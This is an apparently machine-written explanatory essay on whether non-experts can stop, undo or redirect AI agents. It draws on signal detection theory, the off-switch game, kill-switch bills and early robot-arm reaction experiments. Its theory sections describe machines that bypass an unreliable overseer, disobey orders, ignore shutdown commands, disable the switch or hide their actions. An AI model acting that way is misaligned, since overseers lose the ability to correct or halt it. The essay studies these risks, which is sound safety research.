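# Can non-experts reliably stop and redirect AI agents?

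## What stop, reverse and redirect commands ask of a person

An AI agent is a software system or robot that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person dictating each step. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits, an agent can open a browser, read a page, fill in a form and go on to the next task. The overseer is the person who watches that work and can interrupt or change it, often with a few simple commands such as "stop", "undo" and "do this instead". Researchers have mostly studied separately whether people with no technical training can learn those commands, give them in time and pick the right one.

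In an ordinary case, a woman asks an agent to tidy an inbox of 4,000 messages by filing receipts, archiving newsletters and deleting old promotions. She watches the actions scroll past and, about forty in, sees the agent delete a message from her landlord.

If she presses stop, the agent stops acting, but its earlier actions stand, so the landlord's message stays in the bin. A pause is a stop that keeps the task ready to resume, so she can check the inbox and then let the agent carry on from where it was. Reverse tells the agent to undo what it has done (for a moving machine, it can also mean going back the way it came). In the inbox, it would bring back the landlord's message and perhaps others, depending on how far back she asks to go. Redirect changes the goal or the method while the work continues. If she types "only delete mail from companies", the agent goes on tidying under the new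 rule.

She could also take over and do the rest by hand. An intervention is any act of hers that stops, reverses, redirects or takes over the agent's work. Her email program's command set is the full list of commands it offers.

### What each command requires

She can stop the agent on no more than a vague sense that something is wrong. She doesn't need to know why the agent mistook her landlord for an advertiser, how many other messages it handled the same way, or what a better rule would look like. If her sense is wrong, she makes a false stop (halting an action that was fine), which in an inbox wastes a few seconds. The opposite error is a miss, in which she lets a harmful action run.

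Reverse requires more, because there has to be an earlier state that was all right and she has to know which one it was. After forty actions, she has forty points to go back to. The deletion she saw was the latest action, but the agent may have been misreading her instructions since the twelfth. In that case, undoing one action would leave most of the damage in place, and undoing all forty would also remove the good filing. She can easily restore a message from the bin, but some actions can't be undone, such as sending the landlord a reply.

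To redirect an agent, a person has to think of a better alternative without a list to choose from, put it into words, and predict how the agent will act on those words. For example, they might tell an agent to "only delete mail from companies" without realizing that this includes fraud warnings from their bank.

A stop command requires the least of a person when it is harmless for the agent to stand still. That is usually true of an agent sorting an inbox, though a person might stop it after it has emptied one folder and before it has filled the next. It may not be true of a car. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues reported on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, where a working group on autonomous driving asked whether a vehicle has a "safe state" at all, and whether anyone can enforce it unconditionally. Another group, working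 on software that matches applicants to jobs, listed defining a safe state among its difficulties, since nothing there happens in real time. Where the safe state is in doubt, a person also has to know what state the machine will be in once it stops, which makes the command much less simple to use.

### Five steps from noticing to effect

An intervention works only if five things happen in order. The woman has to notice the deletion among the scrolling entries, judge that it is wrong, choose a command that fits the problem, and give it in time. Then the agent has to act on it.

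Langer and colleagues define human oversight as a person monitoring and intervening in a task that an AI system supports, to reduce the risks sufficiently. They name four conditions for effective oversight. "Epistemic access" means, roughly, that the overseer can find out what is going on, which she needs in order to notice and judge a problem. "Causal power" means that she can change what is going on, which includes having a working command and an agent that responds to it. The other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, are easy to overlook. An overseer can see the problem and be able to stop the agent, but not do so because she is tired or wants the job finished.

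Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones did. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

Even if she succeeds at each of her steps 90% of the time and the agent obeys 90% of the time, about 41% of the harmful actions still get through. Each 90% is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did, so the rates can be multiplied even if the steps depend on one another. The 90% is illustrative rather than measured, and the real rates surely differ between steps and between agents.

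Making one of the five steps perfect raises the chain's success rate from 59% to about 66%. To reach 90%, every step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. Even if four steps succeed 99% of the time, a fifth that succeeds 50% of the time lowers the rate for the whole chain to 48%. An experiment that tests a single step, such as how fast people press a button once a light comes on, can therefore produce an excellent result without showing whether the whole chain is reliable.

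This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because an agent that repeats a mistake gives its overseer more than one chance to catch it. If she had an independent 59% chance of catching each wrong deletion, she would have about an 83% chance of catching at least one of two. But the chances are rarely independent, because someone who thought the first deletion was sensible will probably think the same of the second, for the same reason. A second chance also helps little if the first mistake was irreversible.

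### The time budget

Whether a person can complete the fourth step, giving the command in time, depends on how quickly the agent acts and how quickly the person decides. Say the agent acts every 3 seconds, and the woman needs 10 seconds to read an entry and decide whether it is wrong. If the agent deletes the landlord's message at second 0, it acts again at seconds 3, 6 and 9 before she presses stop at second 10. Those three extra actions happen even though she was looking at the right line from the start and made no mistake. If she could decide in 5 seconds, there would be one extra action. If she still needed 10 seconds but the agent acted every second, there would be nine before she pressed stop.

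That is the favourable case, in which she happens to be reading the right entry. If she tries to read every entry, she falls behind. In five minutes the agent takes 100 actions and she gets through 30. The thirtieth action happened a minute and a half in, so she judges it about three and a half minutes late, after the agent has taken 70 more. In practice she will skim, or read a few entries and trust the rest, and then the step most likely to fail is the first rather than the fourth.

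An agent could instead wait for her approval before each action. Working alone, at one action per message, the agent would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to finish the inbox. If she spent 10 seconds checking each action, the job would take more than 14 hours, including 11 hours of her reading. Few people would use such an agent for long, and few of those who did would keep checking each action carefully.

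Pausing an agent requires only a quick judgement that something is wrong. The user can then take as long as she likes to decide whether to reverse the agent's actions, redirect it or let it continue. This works for an agent managing an inbox, but not for a car in the fast lane, where stopping is itself dangerous. A pause also doesn't undo anything the agent did while the user was deciding whether to pause it.

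### Two senses of "non-expert"

A "non-expert" may lack technical knowledge of how the agent works or subject knowledge of the task, and people confuse the two. Suppose a solicitor and a software engineer each watch the same agent draft a lease. The solicitor notices at once that the repair clause is missing, but may not know that closing the browser tab leaves the agent running on a server. The engineer knows the agent will keep running, but approves the lease without the clause.

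Someone without subject knowledge struggles to judge whether an action is wrong, and even more to redirect the agent, which requires supplying a better alternative. Someone without technical skill may misread the log or choose the reverse command for an action it cannot undo. Langer and colleagues report that one of the Dagstuhl working groups proposed separately measuring overseers' knowledge of the domain, the AI model and the oversight task. Knowledge of the oversight task includes knowing which commands exist and when to use them, and a person could plausibly learn this without learning anything about how models work.

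A non-expert is someone with no training in how the agent works, who may still know the task's subject well. The woman with the inbox knows her own mail better than anyone. If the same agent handles her tax return, she may understand neither the agent nor the subject, although her technical skill is unchanged. The Dagstuhl participants raised the similar case of parents overseeing an AI system that their children use. These parents presumably know the child far better than the software.

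Subject knowledge can help considerably. Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University described to the seminar how ordinary users had found and documented algorithmic harms that formal audits often missed. But those users were investigating, with time to experiment and compare notes, and did not have to decide within ten seconds.

Shortening the list of choices can help an overseer who lacks either kind of knowledge. The driving group imagined a remote overseer responsible for a whole fleet, whom each vehicle calls in a critical situation. It suggested giving that person the vehicle's type, its location and the reason for the call, along with possible courses of action, perhaps as a short menu of prepared options. With a menu, the overseer only has to recognize the right way to redirect the vehicle rather than invent it, as long as the right option is listed. Passengers in this scheme can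 only contact the overseer.

### What the law assumes

EU and U.S. lawmakers have focused on the organisations that deploy AI and the companies that develop it, rather than on users like the woman with the inbox. For high-risk AI systems, Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act call for an overseer who can intervene while the system is in use, for instance by stopping it or overriding its output, as Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden summarised them for Langer and colleagues. Once those duties apply, the organisation that deploys the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Private end-users have no oversight duty. In the United States, two kill-switch bills from 2026 would place the duty on developers, but neither is law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability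 to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee as of 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also leave the switch with the companies. The Senate blocked his attempt to fast-track it on 16 September, after Senator Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

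Unlike the stop button in an email program, this kind of kill switch acts on a model that serves many people at once. The House bill reserves it for serious incidents, which would not include the deletion of a landlord's letter. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, run by companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act after a "covered incident", meaning either unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage, or the sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down.

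Because a full stop can be the wrong command, the U.S. House of Representatives text would require officials writing the rules to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. They would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Paul raised the same concern about the Senate bill, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug-prescription software. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* adds a more practical difficulty. When a company buys software that contains an AI system, someone has to decide whether the vendor or the customer's own head of IT can shut it down.

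Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, would rather have mandatory monitoring than a shutdown mechanism because he thinks agents do not yet seize computers and resist being turned off, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). Monitoring helps with the first step of the chain, while a shutdown mechanism secures the last. Another House proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, tries to cover both. Giella reports that it would direct the federal standards institute, NIST, to write standards for monitoring agents in real time and for letting people grant and revoke an agent's access. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes those standards as meant for organisations that use agents, which leaves out people who use them at home.

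## Theory: how reliable a stop signal needs to be

Someone watching an agent seldom knows for certain that an action is harmful. They have to decide whether the evidence they have, such as an odd line in a log, is enough to press stop. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well people make such decisions and to work out how readily they should stop. Computer scientists use the off-switch game, a simple mathematical model, to study when a machine serves a fallible person better by letting them stop it.

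### Hits, misses and false stops

Signal detection theory covers choices between two answers on uncertain evidence. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) sets out the four possible outcomes. An overseer can stop a harmful action (a hit), fail to stop one (a miss), stop a safe action (a false stop), or correctly leave a safe action alone. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) already treated hitting a robot's stop button as a choice with these four outcomes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who check AI systems for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

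Suppose a user watches an agent take 1,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. The user stops 80% of the harmful actions and 5% of the safe ones.

- Harmful actions caught: 10 × 0.80 = 8
- Harmful actions missed: 10 − 8 = 2
- False stops: 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50
- Share of her stops that are warranted: 8 ÷ 57.5 ≈ 14%

About six in every seven of the overseer's stops are mistakes, although she judges 95% of the safe actions correctly. Only 10 of the 1,000 actions are harmful, so even a 5% error rate on the 990 safe ones produces far more mistaken stops than warranted ones. If 100 of the actions were harmful, 64% of her stops would be warranted with no change in her skill. A safer agent therefore makes its overseer look worse, even before the rarity of harmful actions makes her less vigilant.

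Accuracy is a poor measure here because she is right about roughly 95% of the actions, while someone who never pressed stop would be right about 99%.

Signal detection theory deals with this by separating two things. Imagine that each action gives the overseer an impression of wrongness that falls somewhere on a scale. Safe actions cluster around a low point and harmful ones around a higher point, and in the basic version of the theory both clusters are bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion is the point on the scale above which she presses stop. To find d′, convert the hit rate and the false-stop rate into standard deviations with the z function, the inverse of the bell curve's running total, and subtract:

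d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.05) ≈ 0.842 − (−1.645) ≈ 2.49

With a d′ of zero, the curves coincide and she stops harmful and safe actions at the same rate. To stop 99% of the harmful actions and only 1% of the safe ones, she would need a d′ of about 4.65. Half of her stops would still be false, because 1% of the 990 safe actions and 99% of the 10 harmful ones both equal 9.9.

Telling an overseer to be more careful mostly shifts her criterion, so she misses fewer harmful actions but makes more false stops. To raise her d′, she needs better evidence or a better understanding of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely, and whether the overseer can notice them and tell them apart. A non-expert who knows her own mail well may have a high d′ for deletions but a very low one for changes to the account's security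 settings.

An interface can also shift the criterion without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) illustrates this with two imaginary forensic analysts who use different AI tools, each trusting their own. Researchers who report only accuracy or agreement with the AI can't tell whether one tool has made its user demand more evidence than the other analyst does.

### How readily to stop

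The right criterion depends on what each kind of error costs. An overseer should stop when the expected cost of letting the action run is higher than the expected cost of halting it. Some rearranging turns that into a rule about the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often this evidence turns up with harmful actions than with safe ones. She should stop when the ratio exceeds

(P(safe) ÷ P(harmful)) × (cost of a false stop ÷ cost of a miss)

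This version assigns no loss to a correct decision. Suppose the agent deletes a message from a named person rather than a company, which happens in 30% of harmful actions and 3% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio is then 10. If a miss is only as bad as a false stop, the threshold is 99, so she should let the deletion go because the chance that it is harmful is still only about 9%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false stop, the threshold falls to 1, and she should stop the agent at once.

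The same woman, with the same d′ of 2.49, would do best with very different criteria depending on the costs:

| Cost of a miss, in false stops | Threshold | Caught, of 10 | False stops, of 990 | Stops warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 2.7 | 1 | 73% |
| 36 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 50 | 14% |
| 99 | 1 | 8.9 | 106 | 8% |
| 990 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 372 | 3% |

Her original behaviour, with 8 catches and about 50 false stops, is right if a miss is about 36 times as bad as a false stop. If a miss is 99 times as bad, she is too reluctant to stop. By stopping more readily she would catch about 8.9 harmful actions and make about 106 false stops, and the total harm from her errors would fall from the equivalent of about 248 false stops to about 212. That improvement is modest, and about eleven in twelve of her stops would be false. A real person might lose patience well before reaching that rate.

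An automatic alarm could help her more. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person working with a detector should need less evidence to stop an action when the detector has flagged it than when it hasn't. Suppose the detector is exactly as good as she is, with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and its mistakes are independent of hers. If a miss is still as bad as 99 false stops, she could catch about 9.4 of the 10 harmful actions while making about 51 false stops instead of 106. This result depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. If she and the detector both judge by the sender's name, they will tend to miss the same deletions.

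### The off-switch game

In the cases so far, the machine could not choose whether to stop. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) started from the worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. They asked what would change if the machine's goal was to benefit a person but it was unsure what that person wanted.

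In their game, the machine moves first. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the machine off. Her decision gives the machine information because she knows what the action is worth to her, while the machine has only an estimate.

For example, an action might be worth +10 to the person overseeing the agent with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. She makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the action would help or harm her.

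- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch off: 0
- Defer to her: 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

If the person never errs, deferring is worth 6 and acting is worth 2. If she errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5. Deferring remains the best choice until her error rate, e, reaches 0.4, where both options are worth 2. That is also the machine's chance of doing harm if it acts alone. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, a machine that would otherwise act should defer as long as the person errs less often than it would.

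By this standard, an overseer can be quite unreliable and still be worth asking if the machine is unsure whether its action is good. But if the machine is 95% sure, acting is worth 9 and deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth only 8.5, so the machine does better to bypass that person.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, deferring to her is never worse than acting, however confident the machine is, because she blocks only the actions that would have hurt her. But if her stops are unrelated to the action's value, the machine learns nothing from them. In the example, deferring is worth 1 when she decides by coin toss (e = 0.5). The paper illustrates unreliable stops with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

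A single error rate hides an important difference, though. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, let the person err at one rate on good actions and at another on bad ones. With f for her false-stop rate and m for her miss rate, deferring in the example is worth

6 × (1 − f) − 4 × m

A miss, in which the overseer lets a bad action go ahead, has the same result as if the machine had never asked her. A false stop blocks a good action that would otherwise have happened. An overseer who approves nearly everything therefore gives the machine little reason to consult her, but no reason to avoid her. One who stops it too readily does give it a reason to avoid her, yet under signal detection theory she should stop it readily when misses do serious harm.

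The inbox figures help reconcile these two results. Suppose each safe action gains the woman 1 point, each harmful one loses her L points, and 1% of actions are harmful. At her original hit rate of 0.80 and false-stop rate of 0.05, about six in seven of her stops are wrong, but a machine playing the off-switch game for her benefit should still defer to her whenever L is between about 6 and 470. When L is below 6, her false stops lose more points than her correct stops save, so the machine should act without deferring. When L is above 470, the harm she misses outweighs the value of the safe actions she allows, so the machine should switch itself off.

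The range changes if the machine estimates the chance of harm differently. If it puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100, it will have no reason, by its own estimate, to defer to her until L passes about 620. Whether that is sensible or disastrous depends on whether the estimate is correct. Designers could make the machine less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches what it actually knows. Extra uncertainty reduces its value, more steeply when it has many actions to choose from.

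### Should robots be obedient?

In the off-switch game, the person makes one decision about one action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them, which is closer to redirecting an agent than to stopping it. The paper compares a robot that follows every order with one that estimates the person's preferences from all her orders so far and then does whatever best fits that estimate.

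If the person sometimes gives wrong orders, the ideal learning robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one in every round, and better in the long run. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying, and it eventually follows an order only when the order is right. The worse the person's orders are, the more the robot eventually gains by second-guessing them, but the more slowly it learns, because bad orders are poor evidence of what the person wants.

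That proof requires the robot to have a correct model of what people can care about. Milli and colleagues dropped this requirement in simulations where a robot chose among ten actions and a simulated person cared about ten features of each. Robots whose models lacked some of those features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. For instance, an inbox agent that considers only the age and sender of a message cannot represent that a message concerns the user's home, so it may treat an order to keep an old letter from the landlord as a mistake. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than a blindly obedient one.

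They also found that a cruder robot can be safer than the theoretically optimal one. The cruder robot assumes the person has whichever preferences would make her orders most likely, and ignores prior beliefs about what people want. It follows her first order as long as some set of preferences would make that order sensible, while the optimal robot may not. Its behavior also stays the same if its designers have misjudged how error-prone she is.

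This gave Milli and colleagues a way to detect a bad model. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks how often it would have obeyed if each had been the first it received. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the plain learner when features were missing and about as well when they weren't. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

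### Stakes, delays and hidden information

In the worked example, the woman errs equally often however much the action matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more favorable model, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Under their formula, a person who errs 10% of the time with 10 points at stake errs about 45% of the time with 1 point at stake and about 1% of the time with 20. That seems reasonable when she can see what is at stake, but she may not be able to, since deleting an eviction notice looks much like deleting a flyer. Suppose nine of the ten harmful actions each do 10 points of damage and the tenth does 1,000. If she catches eight of the small ones and misses the large one, her hit rate is 80%, but she has prevented only about 7% of the damage.

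The game also leaves out the time she spends answering. If each consultation subtracts 1 point for her time, deferring is worth 5 − 10e, so the machine gains by deferring only if she errs less than 30% of the time. If it subtracts 4 points, the machine never gains. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the extreme example of a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. Such a robot would be very safe and practically useless. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, and a "corrigible" machine lets people correct it or switch it off.) If a person's attention is scarce, it matters which actions they check. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies this allocation problem instead of trying to infer what the person wants.

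The off-switch game also has no delay, because the machine waits for the person's answer. With many agents, she has to interrupt an action already under way. If half the damage from a bad action is done before her stop takes effect, and a good action stopped halfway is worth nothing, her supervision is worth 4 − 8e, where e is her error rate. It then beats letting the machine act unsupervised only if her error rate is below 25%, compared with 40% when there is no delay.

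A stop signal can also fail when the game has more than one round. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a machine with 100 rounds to play and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The machine proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut off. It correctly concludes that the action was bad, but it ignores the shutdown because it expects to do more good by staying on for the remaining 99 rounds and proposing something else. The remedy is a third answer, "wait", which means "don't do this, but stay on". If the person could have said "wait" but says "shut off", the machine has no reason to think she would prefer it to carry on. This is a theoretical argument for a larger command set, since with a single button the machine has to guess whether she objects to one action or to all of them.

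Perhaps the assumption least likely to hold for non-experts is that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed it. In their main example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent doesn't. The agent knows whether its deletion code suits the old version or the new one, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely:

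| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns 1 point on average. The pair averages 7/4 points if the agent instead runs the old code without asking and consults her only about the new code, which can crash the machine. So even with a perfectly rational person and an agent that fully shares her interests, the best arrangement has the agent sometimes act without asking her.

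One response is to give the person more information. Garber and colleagues prove that this works if she learns everything the agent knows, since the agent can then always defer to her. In the file example, an agent that could tell her which code it had would let her choose correctly every time and earn 2 points. But they also construct cases in which making the person somewhat better informed, or adding a limited channel for messages, makes it optimal for the agent to defer less, even though the two never do worse overall. And a non-expert who receives the agent's full report may not understand what "compatible with version 1.0" means, which leaves her about as uninformed as before.

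### Obeying every stop

In all of these results, the machine calculates whether a stop command is worth obeying. Some designers would have it obey without making that calculation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a programmer's error in the machine's model of human values can remove its reason to follow a shutdown command, so that it resists when people most need to stop it. Carey argued that obedience should depend on something simpler, such as one small module that engineers have checked, rather than on a complete and correct account of what people want.

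The arithmetic of the off-switch game gives him some support. In the earlier example, the machine estimates a 95% chance that its action is good, and the person errs 10% of the time. If the 95% is correct, obeying her loses 0.5 points per action (8.5 instead of 9). If the true figure is 60%, overriding her loses 3 points (2 instead of 5). Always obeying therefore scores higher on average if the true figure is 60% for more than about one in seven of the machine's 95% estimates. A machine with a reliable measure of how often its estimates were too high could correct for this itself, but the rule is meant for machines that nobody trusts to have one.

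Another, more basic reason for the rule is that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that is already trying to serve the person's interests, and building one is an unsolved problem, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap. If the machine can learn what the person wants from other sources, it may gain by disabling the switch, learning what she wants, and then deciding for itself. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to prevent this by giving the machine five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference first and success at the task last, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer.

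An agent that obeys stop signals will also obey mistaken ones. For the woman with the inbox, that could mean about 106 needless halts in every 1,000 actions, which she may well accept if each one wastes a few seconds. Mistaken stops do more harm if the wrong person can reach the button. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual. The harm can be greater still if a machine has no safe state to stop in, although Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the stop button in the EU's AI Act as a way to halt a system "in a safe state".

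A machine could also obey every stop request but keep people from pressing the button, for instance by hiding what it is doing. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt (2023), as *Corrigibility Transformation* summarises them, therefore require the machine to shut down on request, keep the person informed enough to make that request when it would help, and ensure that shutting down does no harm. Even so, one of the formal guarantees in *Human Control* (2023) holds only if the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and the woman with the inbox makes about 50 such requests in 1,000 actions.

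*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether one rule can suit every case, and makes the requirement depend on the circumstances. It also drops the common condition that a machine should never try to cause its own shutdown, because a machine whose next action would be catastrophic should be free to encourage someone to stop it.

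## Laboratory experiments with robots that must be stopped

In the off-switch game, a late stop is just a number to subtract. Engineers began measuring how long people take to stop a robot in the 1980s, because technicians were working within reach of robot arms strong enough to crush them. According to *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987), 27 of 36 people injured by robots in Sweden were adjusting, repairing or programming a machine at the time. To program an arm, a technician stands beside it and steers it through its task with a teach pendant, a hand-held control box. The technician can see when the arm goes the wrong way, and halting it usually makes nothing worse. Overseeing an agent's work in an inbox is harder, because the overseer has to read an entry before she can tell whether it is wrong. The stopping times in these experiments are therefore probably close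 to the best an overseer could hope for.

### Half a second on average

*Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) describes an experiment that Sugimoto and colleagues ran in Japan in 1984. The eleven participants were seven male students, three women and one older person. Each pressed a button on a pendant to make a robot arm rise, but the arm came towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. On average, they responded 0.53 seconds after the arm began to move.

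An average is a poor basis for a safety rule, since many people are slower than average. The Japanese calculation therefore added two standard deviations, which gave 1.42 seconds. In that time an arm moving at 14 cm/s travels:

14 × 1.42 ≈ 20 cm

A worker teaching the arm might have their face 20 to 30 cm from it, so the arm would stop just short of the face. The Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association recommended a teaching speed of 14 cm/s on this basis. American and international standards allowed 25 cm/s. At that speed, the arm would travel about 35 cm before the same slow responder stopped it. Helander and Karwan called the higher limit "clearly arbitrary".

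The Japanese limit of 1.42 seconds is less reliable than it looks. It is two standard deviations above the average, which would cover about 98% of responses if the times followed a bell curve. But the standard deviation is about 0.45 seconds, nearly as large as the average, and a bell curve with those figures would put more than one response in ten before the arm had moved. Without assuming a bell curve, the average and standard deviation guarantee only that at most one response in five took longer than the limit. The true share is probably much smaller, but eleven people are too few to establish it.

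It also isn't clear what the participants did. According to Helander and Karwan's report, they released the button they were already holding, but according to *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, which the same two researchers wrote with John Etherton, they pushed a stop button. If the participants only had to let go, someone who has to find and reach for a separate stop button would need longer than 0.53 seconds. Neither account mentions whether anyone had warned the participants that the arm would go wrong.

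### Perception, decision and movement

Helander and Karwan divided the delay into three parts, which they proposed to measure separately:

T = Tp + Td + Tm

Perception time, Tp, lasts until the worker has recognized the movement as possibly dangerous. It depends on how easy the movement is to see, which they expressed as a single score, λ. The score combines the arm's speed and size, its contrast with the background, and the demands of whatever else the worker is doing. With their example values, in milliseconds, the formula is

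Tp = 50 + 250 × e^−(λ − δ)

where δ is the lowest score at which a worker could reasonably notice the movement. At that threshold, perception takes 300 milliseconds, and it falls towards 50 as the movement becomes more obvious. A worker whose back is turned is below the threshold and may never notice.

They treated decision time, Td, as a constant that differs from person to person. For movement time, Tm, they used Fitts' law, a standard formula for aimed movements:

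Tm = k × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the stop button, S is the button's size, and k is between about 70 and 120 milliseconds.

Suppose a robot arm is 20 cm from a worker and moving toward her at 25 cm/s. It will touch her in 0.8 seconds. She takes 0.2 seconds to perceive the danger and 0.2 to decide what to do. If her hand is 20 cm from a button 2.5 cm wide, reaching it takes about 0.31 seconds (with k at 100 milliseconds). She presses the button after 0.71 seconds, when the arm is a little over 2 cm away. If the button were half as wide, she would press it just as the arm reached her.

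The arm also keeps moving briefly after she presses the button. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, added the time the robot's controller takes to react and the time its brakes take to work. If those delays totaled only a tenth of a second in the example, the arm would hit her even with the larger button.

Speed helps only a worker who decides to press. Helander and Karwan therefore counted two ways to get hurt:

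P(injury) = P(responding too late) + P(deciding in time that the movement is safe)

They modelled the second term with signal detection theory and worried mainly about how management would affect it. If restarting the robot is a nuisance and there is pressure to "keep the line moving", a worker may wait for too much evidence of danger before she stops it, and a larger button would not change that.

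### Watching for a fault

*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* includes a pilot experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. In each trial, a robot arm moved back and forth between a starting point and a target 20 to 30 times, and overshot the target three times. The experimenters told the men to hit an emergency button when the arm overshot, and let them practise on two overshoots beforehand, so the men knew what the fault would look like and where it would happen, but not when.

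| Arm speed | Approximate reaction time | Distance past the target |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | 0.40 s | 6 cm |
| 25 cm/s | 0.31 s | 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm/s | 0.25 s | 10.9 cm |

The men reacted sooner when the arm moved faster, presumably because its overrun was easier to see. Tripling the speed therefore raised the overrun by only about 80%. Slowing a machine down gives its overseer more time, but the overseer also takes longer to notice a problem, which uses up some of the extra time.

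People may also give themselves too little room near a slow machine. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment in which Mitsuo Nagamachi of Hiroshima University asked students to stand as close to an approaching robot arm as they thought safe. At 14 cm/s, the median distance was 1.3 cm, which the arm would cover in less than a tenth of a second. At 46 cm/s, the median was 19.5 cm, which it would cover in about 0.4 seconds. Even the nine men in the pilot, who were waiting for a fault with a button ready, could not have stopped the slower arm in time.

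In another of Nagamachi's experiments, the robot dropped a part beneath its arm and paused, and students rated the danger of picking the part up. They judged pauses of three and four seconds completely safe at every speed. Nagamachi thought even those pauses would be unsafe in a factory. Helander and Karwan were less sure that the students had misjudged the danger, since the laboratory setting probably encouraged them to call the pauses safe. The same doubt applies to the 1.3 cm figure.

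Most real overseers have other work to do while they watch. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, had five students and four industrial workers perform another task while monitoring a robot, which they had to stop when it moved unexpectedly. The robot travelled further before they stopped it when the other task was more demanding, when the robot moved faster, or when the unexpected movement began at the edge of their vision. It also travelled further in dim light (10 lux, much darker than an office), but brightening the room beyond 100 lux made no difference. Beauchamp recommended that robots without a dead-man switch, which halts the machine when the operator lets go, move no faster than 17 cm/s when people are nearby.

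*Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* argued that slow reactions might not be the main problem, because a technician absorbed in programming may not detect an unexpected movement at all. An average stopping distance leaves out anyone who never pressed the button, so a later study, *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast*, was designed to measure how often people failed to respond to an unexpected movement as well as how far the arm overran. Its participants were nine men in their twenties who did not program or maintain robots for a living.

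Reactions to unexpected robot faults are difficult to test. Helander and Karwan pointed out that faults soon stop being unexpected if experimenters produce them often. But if one movement in 1,000 went wrong and each took five seconds, an experimenter would wait nearly an hour and a half for every fault. In the pilot, between 10% and 15% of movements were faulty. People stay alert at that rate, so we can learn little from such experiments about how someone would react after watching a reliable machine all afternoon.

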